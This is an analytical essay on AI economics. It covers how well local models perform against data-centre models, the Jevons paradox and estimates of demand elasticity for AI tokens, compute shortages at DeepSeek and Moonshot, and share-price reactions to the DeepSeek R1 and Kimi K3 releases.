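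Other users care less about cost. A law firm or hospital may have text it cannot send to any outside company, however good the contract. A local model also keeps working without an internet connection or when a provider has technical problems. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google all had service problems within a few hours, according to a news report quoted in *Small Is Beautiful (Updated 2x)*. These reasons can justify the $17.93 or even the $122 in the table, but they apply to only some of the work people give to AI.

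Users can combine local and cloud models. The search company Perplexity launched a product in 2026 that starts every task on the user's own machine and asks permission before it sends a step to a stronger model in the cloud. The better the local models are, the more work such a system can keep on the user's machine.

### What *Intelligence per Watt* measured

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to find out how many ordinary queries local models can already answer, using a set of about a million. Half were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT, and nearly all the others were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics. The set also included 38,500 multiple-choice exam questions. Every query was a single question with a single answer.

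They then tested more than 20 models, mostly from the Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families. They counted a model as local if it used no more than 20 billion weights per token. The hardware ranged from an Apple desktop to Nvidia and AMD data-centre chips. On questions with a known answer, a model succeeded if it answered correctly. On the chat prompts, another AI model compared the tested model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as success.

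The best local model of 2023 succeeded on 23.2 per cent of queries, the best of 2024 on 48.7 per cent, and the best of 2025, gpt-oss-120b, on 71.3 per cent. The share of correct answers per watt of power rose 5.3-fold over the two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. But part of the improvement came from using bigger machines. The 2024 model had 8 billion weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion and ran on a computer with 128 GB of memory.

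The study's best-known figure is higher, at 88.7 per cent. It counts a query as handled if at least one of the local models answered it well. This exaggerates what a user could achieve, because nobody knows in advance which model will be right. One of the two exams offers ten choices per question, so if 20 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 88 per cent of the time. Real models don't guess at random and tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual exaggeration is smaller. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that this effect is why their local models together beat the best of three closed models on some tests. For someone with a single model, 71.3 per cent is the more useful number.

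Success also varied with the type of query. At least one small model gave a good answer to 98.4 per cent of the chat prompts but only 63.0 per cent of the reasoning problems, and 41 per cent of those in architecture and engineering. The chat score is a weak test of quality, because gpt-oss-120b scored 89.2 per cent by the same measure and GPT-5 only 81.9. The judge probably could not tell strong models apart on easy prompts. On the reasoning problems, GPT-5 scored 82.9 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 65.0.

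To estimate savings, the researchers simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. Software sent each query either to one of four small models on an M4 Max or to Qwen3-235B in a data centre, which handled 16 requests at a time:

| How queries were divided | Energy saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice every time | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| Right choice 80% of the time | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| Right choice 60% of the time | 48.4% | 44.5% |

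The savings are compared with sending every query to Qwen3-235B. When the software chose wrongly, the query went to the large model, so quality did not suffer.

The cost column does not include the price of an Apple computer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the prices that customers paid for each model on OpenRouter, which was zero for the smallest model. They therefore measured how much cheaper small models are than large ones when both run in data centres. They say that most of the savings came from using smaller models, not from local hardware. A data centre could also send easy queries to small models, and it would gain from processing queries in batches.

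### Whether data centres would still be needed

Many investors learned of the study from *If this is true, the hyperscalers are toast*, by the investment strategist Joachim Klement (2026). He wrote that if the results held, "we will hardly need any data centres in the future". He calculated that local models did at least as well as closed ones on 81.2 per cent of queries, and concluded that data centres might be the worst investment in AI. *Small Is Beautiful (Updated 2x)* agrees, and predicts that data centres will be used only for training and for running a few very expensive models.

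Several of Klement's figures do not support this conclusion. He writes that local models typically do seven times as much per watt as models in the cloud, but the study found that data-centre chips beat desktop computers on every measure. The sevenfold advantage was for an iPhone over a desktop machine running the same small model. The phone took 37 seconds per query against 3.5 on Apple's desktop chip, so its advantage in total energy was only about twofold. Klement also puts the market open to small models at about $10 trillion, a third of the US economy. The closest figure in the study is $9.3 trillion, but that is for Qwen3-235B, which the researchers ran in a data centre, and they describe such figures as upper limits.

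Klement is also more optimistic about the hardest reasoning problems than the evidence supports. The study gives two success rates for them, about 51 per cent in a chart caption and under 5 per cent in the text, and he used the higher one. The lower one is more plausible because the researchers defined this group as the problems that none of their models could reliably solve.

The mix of queries matters more than any of these details. Saad-Falcon and colleagues chose equal numbers of chat prompts and reasoning problems, and the small models averaged 80.7 per cent. With nine reasoning problems for every chat prompt, the average would be 66.5 per cent. Neither mix includes long tasks in which an AI agent takes many steps and uses software tools, and Klement concedes that local models succeed at fewer than half of those.

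Such tasks use far more computing than a chat. *Small Is Beautiful (Updated 2x)* describes a test in which Bloomberg and the testing company Vals AI had several models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. The job cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5. At Fable's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, it used at least about a million tokens. Suppose 90 of every 100 requests are chats of 1,000 tokens and the other ten are agent tasks of a million tokens. Moving every chat to a local machine would remove 90 per cent of the data centre's requests but less than 1 per cent of its tokens. Klement treats a share of queries as if it were a share of computing.

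Klement's view has some historical support. In the 1960s, companies rented time on shared computers, a business that declined once they could afford their own machines, and Novaknown expects rented AI to decline in the same way. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that personal computers succeeded because they were good enough for what people wanted to do, even without outperforming mainframes. But much computing later moved back to rented machines in the cloud. Brookings describes a mixed outcome for AI, in which companies train models centrally and users' devices adapt them to their owners.

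Local AI therefore threatens what companies can earn from simple requests more than it threatens total demand for data centres. Even the threat to earnings is limited, because casual users can already chat for free and have no financial reason to buy a $6,699 laptop.

### How far home computers are behind

Klement's view would become more plausible if home computers caught up quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that run on a single RTX 5090 graphics card with the best models of any kind. Models on the card matched the best models from six or seven months earlier on three measures based on test questions, and from 12 months earlier on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Epoch AI had not published a newer estimate by late November 2026.

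One of Epoch AI's data points illustrates this lag. In late July 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights, which fits on the card at 4 bits. It scored 53 on an index that combines several tests, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 less than eight months earlier. GPT-5 came out about a week after the Qwen3 release and scored 69.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AI that runs on consumer hardware is years behind the frontier. His view is compatible with Epoch AI's numbers if the two measure different things. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models to well-known tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. Its tests also leave out long agent tasks, where small models are weakest. An RTX 5090 also costs more than most people's entire computer. For a typical laptop with 16 GB of memory, I think a gap of years is probably closer to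 the truth.

 

The gpt-oss-120b example supports this. Novaknown puts the model at about the level paid models had reached at the end of 2024, nearly two years before its post. This overstates the lag for people who keep up with new releases, since stronger models now fit on the same MacBook, but many users don't keep up. The general gap between open-weight and closed models was much shorter, about four months in early 2026, because that figure includes models that only a data centre or a very expensive workstation can run.

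Small models should keep improving. The Stanford team expects the efficiency of local AI to double or triple each year, according to IBM Research's *The future of AI is in your hands*. IBM makes the Granite models in the study and has an interest in that forecast, though the measured rate of about 2.3 times a year falls within the range. But frontier models are improving too, so a personal computer that can do today's data-centre work in a year's time will replace data centres only for people who still want the same work done.

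### New machines and the price of memory

Hardware makers are betting that demand for local AI will grow. In June 2026 Nvidia announced the RTX Spark, a chip that gives a laptop 128 GB of shared memory, enough for a model with 120 billion weights. Apple says connected Mac Studios can run models up to three times as fast as a single one. Nvidia has also released software that divides AI work among the computers in a home. Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculate that the memory available to AI chips in consumer machines grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025.

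Memory is now the expensive part. Tsai quotes the technology writer John Gruber's complaint that Apple offers nothing between the basic 96 GB and a 256 GB version that costs $4,000 more. That is $25 per extra gigabyte, and at this rate the 336 GB that R1 needs would cost $8,400 without a processor. Apple's prices include a profit margin, so they do not show what the memory cost Apple.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that if memory prices keep rising, larger models may take longer to become practical on local machines. Fewer people would buy a new computer that can run a good model, and some manufacturers might put less memory in their computers.

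Data centres need a lot of memory too, so building more of them tends to raise the price of memory. Laptop owners can't spread that cost over many users as data-centre owners can. If companies build fewer data centres, memory should become cheaper, making it more attractive to run models at home just when data-centre owners are looking for customers.

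## Whether cheaper AI reduces or increases spending on computing

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 expected companies to buy fewer chips once each AI task needed less computing. Others thought cheaper AI would attract so much extra use that companies would buy more chips. They took this idea from an 1865 book about coal.

### Jevons's argument about coal

In *The Coal Question*, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would use up Britain's coal sooner, because they made coal-powered work cheaper and people would then want much more of it. In one of his examples, Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third between 1830 and 1863, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold.

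Economists call this outcome the Jevons paradox or Jevons effect. The Scottish example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Britain was building railways at the time and would have needed far more iron anyway. Spending on computing for AI could likewise rise for reasons other than lower prices.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the argument to AI hours before US markets opened on 27 January 2025. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote on X, and predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. Nadella had an $80 billion data-centre programme to defend, but whether the argument holds depends on how much more AI customers use when prices fall.

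### When a price cut raises spending

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity e is the same at every price p, then

use = A × p⁻ᵉ

spending = p × use = A × p¹⁻ᵉ

where A is a constant that reflects the size of the market. When e is greater than 1, the exponent 1 − e is negative, so a lower price raises total spending. When e is less than 1, use still rises but spending falls. A 90 per cent price cut has these effects:

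| Elasticity | Use after the cut | Spending after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | Half as much |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | Twice as much |

A fairly small error in the elasticity can therefore turn a forecast of falling spending into one of rising spending.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) sets out this condition for a market in which competition keeps the price equal to the cost of serving customers, so everything customers spend goes on computing. But sellers can also cut prices by accepting lower profits, which doesn't change the computing needed per token. With an elasticity of 0.7, a 90 per cent price cut that came entirely out of profit margins would halve customers' spending but multiply the computing they used by five.

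Competition among hosts of open-weight models lowers prices mainly by cutting margins, and most of the price gap between R1 and OpenAI's o1 probably reflected margins too. Free weights can therefore increase demand for chips even when they reduce the AI industry's revenue. Sellers can cut prices this way only until their margins run out, and after that prices can fall only as fast as costs.

### Savings in training and savings in inference

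The formula applies to inference, because the computing bill grows with every token a customer uses. Training costs the same however many people later use the model. A cheaper training run doesn't directly lower the cost of producing a token, so the elasticity of demand for tokens is of little use in predicting what a developer will do with the savings.

In his essay on DeepSeek, Dario Amodei argued that a more intelligent model is so valuable that developers put everything they save into training better ones, and end up spending more. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits this pattern, with over four times as many weights as R1. *中国开源大模型Kimi K3，干崩了美股半导体* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes SemiAnalysis's view that K3 would increase demand for chips and memory. K3's design greatly reduces the data traffic needed to keep track of a long conversation, but its 2.8 trillion weights still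 take up more than 1.5 terabytes of the chips' fastest memory, no matter how few people are using it.

Cheaper training also lets more companies develop models. Demirer and colleagues count 43 developers with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December, most of them publishing open-weight models. But a company that can download a good model has less reason to train its own, which saves computing.

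It is hard to tell which of these effects is larger. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The increase at Amodei's own company is consistent with his argument, but the total combines training with inference, and Anthropic had far more customers to serve in 2026.

The distinction between training and inference helps explain why the market reaction to DeepSeek was so hard to judge. The figure that alarmed investors, about $6 million, was for training. Developers can use many of the same chips for inference, so a drop in training demand would hurt Nvidia only if inference demand didn't grow enough to offset it.

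### What the elasticity estimates measure

The lowest estimate comes from *State of AI*, which compared the models on OpenRouter with each other. Models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. If that elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07 held for the whole market, a 90 per cent price cut would reduce spending by nearly 90 per cent.

However, expensive models are usually better than cheap ones. In the same data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost nearly 40 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a small older model, and got about 9,000 times as much use. Such a comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price, because the models also differ in quality. *State of AI* makes no claim about cause, and it mentions some evidence of a Jevons effect among cheap, fast models, which developers built into many products.

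Demirer and colleagues controlled for quality by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model, using 32,539 observations that each cover one host, one model and one day. The elasticity was 0.55 without allowing for differences between models, and 1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model. Their preferred version, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts and for each model's popularity on a given day, gives 1.11. The standard error is 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 1.5. A 90 per cent price cut would halve spending at the low end of that range and more than triple it at the high end.

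Even if the figure of 1.11 were exact, it would be too high for the market as a whole, because it includes customers who merely change hosts. Suppose ten hosts each sell 100 units of the same model. One cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 111 units, but eight of the extra 11 come from the other hosts and only three are new demand. If all ten had cut their prices together, none would have drawn customers from the others and each would have gained about three units, so the elasticity for the market is only 0.3, compared with 1.1 for the single host.

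Some of the response to price may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because the software often picks the host itself, partly on price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run.

To measure how the whole market responds to prices, a researcher needs to know how many people would start using AI, or use more of it, if every price fell. Sales data leave out people who buy nothing, so the researcher has to assume how many there are. In Lisk (2026), a study of OpenRouter published by New York University's business school, lowering the assumed multiplier for the size of the potential market from 2 to 1.5 raised the average elasticity from about 0.78 to about 1.10. These figures also cover only groups of models within OpenRouter, not AI as a whole.

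The last column below shows what each estimate would imply if it did apply to the whole market:

| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity | Spending after a 90% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models | 0.05–0.07 | Falls 88–89% |
| Demirer and colleagues, no allowance for model quality | Hosts of all open-weight models | 0.55 | Falls 65% |
| Demirer and colleagues, preferred version | Hosts of the same model | 1.11 | Rises 29% |
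| Lisk, larger assumed market | Groups of models | 0.78 | Falls 40% |
| Lisk, smaller assumed market | Groups of models | 1.10 | Rises 26% |

All of these estimates use data from OpenRouter, so they reflect its unusual customers. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a blog post by whoisnnamdi, puts the elasticity at "almost exactly one", but it adds little independent support because it also uses OpenRouter data.

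The preferred estimate of Demirer and colleagues also captures only short-run responses, because it relies on price changes from one day to the next. A company can't build a product around a lower price in a day, but over several years it can redesign its products, and people can find uses that nobody considered at the old price. The long-run elasticity is therefore probably higher, and Demirer and colleagues leave open whether it exceeds 1.

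Their price data suggest that customers respond to cheaper AI by buying better AI. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid through OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million input tokens during 2025, because they kept moving to stronger models. Weekly use of OpenRouter grew about fourteenfold in the year after R1's release, so spending there must have grown by roughly as much. Some of that growth came from customers who had previously bought tokens elsewhere.

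When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but much less capable than the best models, gained heavy use that month without visible losses for other models. Fradkin (2025) had already found this difference between releases in a preliminary study, *Demand for LLMs*. This suggests that a cheap model can enlarge the market. But total use of OpenRouter stayed close to its trend after nearly every major release, and there was no comparison group of customers without access to the new model.

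### What companies spent after R1

Chip sales kept growing. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later, according to Taboga. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). This revenue was 2.6 times that of the April 2025 quarter.

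Nvidia did not achieve this simply by taking sales from other chipmakers. Epoch AI estimates that, measured by computing power, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Total capital expenditure by the largest data-centre owners also rose, from $140.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

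Nvidia's sales grew, so anyone who sold its shares in January 2025 because they expected sales to shrink within a year or two was wrong. But the size of the increase is a poor measure of how customers responded to lower prices, because companies buy chips for the demand they expect later. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. The data-centre owners invested more than that in a single quarter, though not all of it was for AI. If they have overestimated future demand, chip sales could still fall.

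### Supply and demand for tokens

In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla try to compare demand with the number of tokens the world's chips could produce. They start with 3.4 million Nvidia chips of two recent types, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and assume that all of them run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights.

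A chip can calculate and read from memory at the same time, so the slower of these activities sets its speed. Emberson and Sevilla worked out the time needed for each, with many users sharing the chips, and corrected the results using 111 test runs on real machines. Their estimates depend heavily on how much text the model has to read before it writes 1,000 tokens:

| Input tokens per request | Output of all 3.4 million chips, tokens per second |
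|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The last row resembles the workload of an agent working through a large amount of code. Such requests cut the chips' output by a factor of 40, so the spread of agents can create a shortage even if the number of users stays the same.

Epoch AI estimates that this capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold, judging by the tokens Google processes and by a worldwide count from Azhar's newsletter, Exponential View. At those rates, demand would nearly triple each year relative to supply.

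How soon this leads to a shortage depends on the starting level of demand, which is very uncertain. The worldwide count is about 5 billion tokens a second, but it probably includes input. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, demand would be less than 0.6 billion output tokens a second, against a capacity of 20 billion, and would take over three years to catch up. Epoch AI also considers what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as some Apple engineers reportedly may, up to $300 worth a day. That could require 4 billion output tokens a second. Capacity for medium-length requests is 6 billion, so demand would catch up within five months.

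Both calculations leave out the chips that developers need for training, which would bring a shortage closer, and the other 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which would delay it.

Tenfold growth in tokens doesn't mean tenfold growth in computing. Many tokens come from small models, and Google's total includes free summaries in search results. AI got cheaper over the same period, so the growth already includes any Jevons effect and can't serve as a separate forecast of demand at a fixed price. Supply may also be growing faster than the 3.4-fold estimate. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, though that is still well below tenfold.

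### Shortages at Moonshot and DeepSeek

Some companies ran short of computing capacity in 2026, even though the world as a whole may have had enough. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions 48 hours after it released Kimi K3 in July. It said requests had far exceeded its forecast and were close to the limit of its machines, 凤凰网 reported.

DeepSeek's users noticed new limits in November. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026), some reached a daily quota after less than two hours, and the app stopped accepting more than about 40,000 characters at a time. Others could not continue long conversations after a few days' break. DeepSeek had published no rules, so these details come from users and the messages they received.

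The limits applied to the free app and website. Software developers, who pay by the token, had separate limits but also had problems. 第一财经's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026) counts at least five partial outages or faults since the start of October, including one on 15 October that lasted five hours. Weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November.

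These shortages are weaker evidence of a Jevons effect than they seem. DeepSeek's app is free, and almost any useful free service will attract more use than its owner can handle. Some of its users said they would gladly pay, but DeepSeek offered no subscription. Moonshot's customers did pay, and Kimi K3 was expensive for an open-weight model, so its quality probably explains the rush better than its price. The rise of V4.1 Flash is more relevant because developers pay for it, but DeepSeek had released the model only on 10 September, and some of a new model's use replaces use of older ones. US export controls have also limited the chips Chinese companies can buy, so they could run short when American companies did not.

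Still, the behaviour of DeepSeek, whose efficiency had frightened Nvidia's shareholders, counts against the idea that an efficient developer needs few chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that a lack of computing was what really held the company back, according to 第一财经. DeepSeek reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, and observers expected it to spend most of the money on computing.

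### Whether low prices caused the growth

Taboga describes the rise in Nvidia's revenue as the Jevons paradox in practice. A Jevons effect would produce such a rise, but so would several other developments of 2025 and 2026. It helps to separate the things that determine how much computing inference needs:

computing = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × computing per token

Greater efficiency reduces the last factor, and lower prices should raise the first two. Tokens per task also rose as customers moved to reasoning models and agents. Taboga mentions this shift alongside cheaper tokens. If people adopted agents because agents could do new kinds of work, the use of computing would have grown even if prices had stayed the same.

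The growth in agents depended on both better models and cheaper tokens, and the two causes are hard to separate in practice. Far fewer people would let an agent run for hours at o1-preview's prices than at R1's, so part of that growth is a Jevons effect.

Rivalry between developers depends less on prices, because a company that fears falling behind will buy chips whether or not tokens are getting cheaper. Microsoft, Meta and the Stargate partners announced large spending plans before the market reacted to DeepSeek, so at least some of Nvidia's growth in 2025 was already coming. No one knows how chip sales would have changed without the gains in efficiency. They might have grown more slowly because fewer people could afford AI, or faster because each task would have needed more chips. The figures show that spending did not collapse, but they are consistent with both possibilities.

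Price cuts to an existing model would provide a better test, since its quality stays the same. Such cuts are rare among closed models. Demirer and colleagues find that prices changed in an average week for only 0.9 per cent of closed-model use on OpenRouter, compared with 10.5 per cent for open-weight models. OpenAI did cut the price of o3 by 80 per cent in June 2025, but total spending on o3 would have risen only if customers used more than five times as much of it. Even then, a researcher would need to know how much of the increase came from people who would otherwise have used another model.

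## How markets reacted to later releases, including Kimi K3

AI shares around the world fell again as the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, eighteen months after R1. The S&P 500 lost 1.5 per cent over that day and the next, as much as on the day of Nvidia's record loss. K3 was not especially cheap, and nobody outside Moonshot could download it yet, but commentators soon spoke of a second DeepSeek moment.

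### What Moonshot announced

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced a model with 2.8 trillion weights that could take in a million tokens at a time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked K3 third on its Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 came first on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models by how well they program web pages. The Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 reported in *Kimi击穿开源天花板，全球科技股3日蒸发4700亿美元* that K3 scored 1,679 points there to Fable's 1,631. If these points work like chess ratings, as Arena's scores usually do, K3 would win about 57 per cent of direct comparisons with Fable. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker than both American models at general reasoning and in-depth research.

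R1 had cost about a 27th as much per token as OpenAI's o1. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which was 60 and 50 per cent of Sol's prices. The real difference was smaller because K3 writes a lot before it reaches an answer. It produced about 130 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, against a median of 63 million for other models. Taboga therefore also compares what it cost to run the whole set of tests:

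| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Cost of all tests, $ | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 4.40 | 712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 640 | 52 |

By this measure K3 was 29 per cent cheaper than Sol, but it was the slowest model in the table. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Grok 4.5, from the American company xAI, were somewhat less capable but cost less than a third as much to test. 证券时报 reports that K3's output price was 100 yuan per million tokens, up from 27 yuan for Moonshot's previous model.

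Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, the deadline it had promised to meet (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Share prices had moved ten days earlier. With R1, the market fell a week after DeepSeek published the weights. Prices did not move in either case when the weights became available.

Investors may still have cared about the promise to release the weights, which was credible because Moonshot had published the weights of earlier models. An analyst told 证券时报 that a closed K3 would have alarmed Wall Street much less, because banks and hospitals could not have run it on their own machines. This claim cannot be tested using share prices, because Moonshot announced the model and promised the weights at the same time.

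### Taboga's comparison of R1 and K3

In October 2026, Marco Taboga of the Banca d'Italia, Italy's central bank, published his comparison of the two market falls. He measured price changes between the closes on Friday 24 and Monday 27 January 2025 for R1, and between the closes on 15 and 17 July 2026 for K3.

| Index or company | R1, in per cent | K3, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
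| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Amazon | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Microsoft | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0 |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Tencent | +1.4 | −1.3 |
| Xiaomi | +0.7 | +3.9 |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1 |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1 |

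Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese AI developers whose shares trade in Hong Kong. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where traders bet on what the companies will be worth once they go public. Few people trade these futures, so their prices are less reliable than share prices.

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after both releases, but different companies lost the most. Taboga attributes this to what investors learned from each release. DeepSeek's claim that R1 was cheap to train threatened chip sales. K3 came with no such claim, but it showed that one more company could supply a model close to the best at close to the usual price. An extra supplier takes customers and pricing power from companies that sell similar models, but does not change how many chips a task needs.

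On this reading, the most exposed companies are those that sell models and little else. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but their shares hardly fell or even rose. Taboga attributes this to complementary assets, the things a seller needs besides the model. These companies have cloud services, devices and many existing customers, which a rival cannot copy by publishing weights. He concludes that free models move profits from one part of the AI industry to another without eliminating them.

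Another explanation is that models are only a small part of what Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi sell, so their shares would hold up even if their AI businesses were in serious trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic are a better test, because they sell little besides AI but have large customer bases and well-developed products. Their futures fell much less than Zhipu's shares, which supports Taboga's explanation, but this evidence is only as reliable as the futures prices.

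Other estimates of the damage to OpenAI and Anthropic were much higher. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade*, a 2026 article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes market analyst Tony Sycamore as saying that $314 billion had disappeared from valuation estimates for the two companies. Even if both had fallen by 5 per cent, a loss that large would require a combined starting value of over $6 trillion. Sycamore's estimate probably covers a longer period than Taboga's or relies on different prices.

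### What else moved prices in those two days

Taboga warns that his figures are raw price changes and do not isolate the effect of either model. The July period included company results, a fall in chip shares that had begun earlier, and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. It also covered two trading days, compared with one for R1. Moonshot announced K3 on the afternoon of 16 July New York time (early on 17 July in Beijing), so most of the first day's trading took place before the announcement.

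Combining his totals with reports of each day's trading gives a rough split:

| Index or company | 16 July, in per cent | 17 July, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Nvidia | −2.4 | −2.2 |
| Alphabet | −4.5 | −2.1 |
| Zhipu | −9.2 | −28.5 |
| MiniMax | −1.8 | −15.6 |

Over half of Nvidia's loss and about two-thirds of Alphabet's came on the first day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) links Alphabet's fall to reports that Google had delayed its next model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and does not mention K3. Zhipu's loss on 16 July cannot have been a reaction to the announcement, which came hours after trading in Hong Kong had ended. The share was already down 7 per cent that morning, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股人工智能概念股走低 智谱跌超7%* (2026).

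Investors had other bad news to react to on the second day. In *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping* (Choe, 2026), the Associated Press reported that oil rose 4.6 per cent after American air strikes on Iran, and that Netflix fell 7.3 per cent after disappointing results. Ten of the S&P 500's 11 sectors lost value. In January 2025, by contrast, most of the index's members rose while AI shares fell, which made it much easier to identify AI as the cause.

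Chip shares had also been falling for weeks because investors worried that prices were too high and that demand might not last. South Korea's main index, which depends heavily on two memory-chip makers, fell 6.4 per cent on one day that week and 8.9 per cent on another. Neither fall was a response to K3, because the Korean market was closed for a holiday on 17 July. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which covers US-listed chip companies, lost about 10 per cent over the week, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), or 12.5 per cent, according to 证券时报. The two days Taboga covers account for 5.8 points of either figure, so the index must have fallen by 4 to 7 per cent between Monday and Wednesday.

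Nvidia fell 2.2 per cent on 17 July, when the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent. If Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the market, a simple event-study calculation puts its expected fall at 2 per cent. That leaves 0.2 percentage points unexplained, compared with 14 on 27 January 2025. K3 may have caused part of the market's fall, but the difference between the two days is still very large.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) adds that chip shares recovered part of their losses late on 17 July as large investors bought at the lower prices. 证券时报 reports that US AI shares lost about $470 billion in 72 hours, less than Nvidia alone had lost on its worst day. Taboga cites a TechTimes headline that puts chip companies' losses at $3.3 trillion. The two estimates are hard to compare because they evidently cover different companies and periods, and neither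 separates K3's effect from other causes.

Taboga's explanation also differs from what many people said at the time. Choe and the Wall Street Journal both wrote that investors feared cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for chips, which is Taboga's explanation for R1. Some investors may have sold chip shares because they assumed K3 was as cheap as R1 had been. If so, they reacted to a cost advantage that K3 mostly lacked, and Taboga's distinction describes what the release meant better than what traders thought.

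The figures for Nvidia support Taboga's view that K3 hurt chipmakers' shares far less than R1 did. But his comparison cannot show that the damage moved to rival Chinese developers, because Zhipu did not list its shares until January 2026 and he has no 2025 price for MiniMax either. R1 might have hit both companies' shares just as hard as K3 did if they had been publicly traded at the time.

### Why Zhipu lost almost half its value

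Zhipu's fall on 17 July is the strongest evidence that K3 itself moved prices. Its shares fell 28.5 per cent, their largest one-day loss, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) and 证券时报. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which covers technology companies in Hong Kong, fell 5 per cent that day, so a share that moves twice as much as the index would have fallen 10 per cent.

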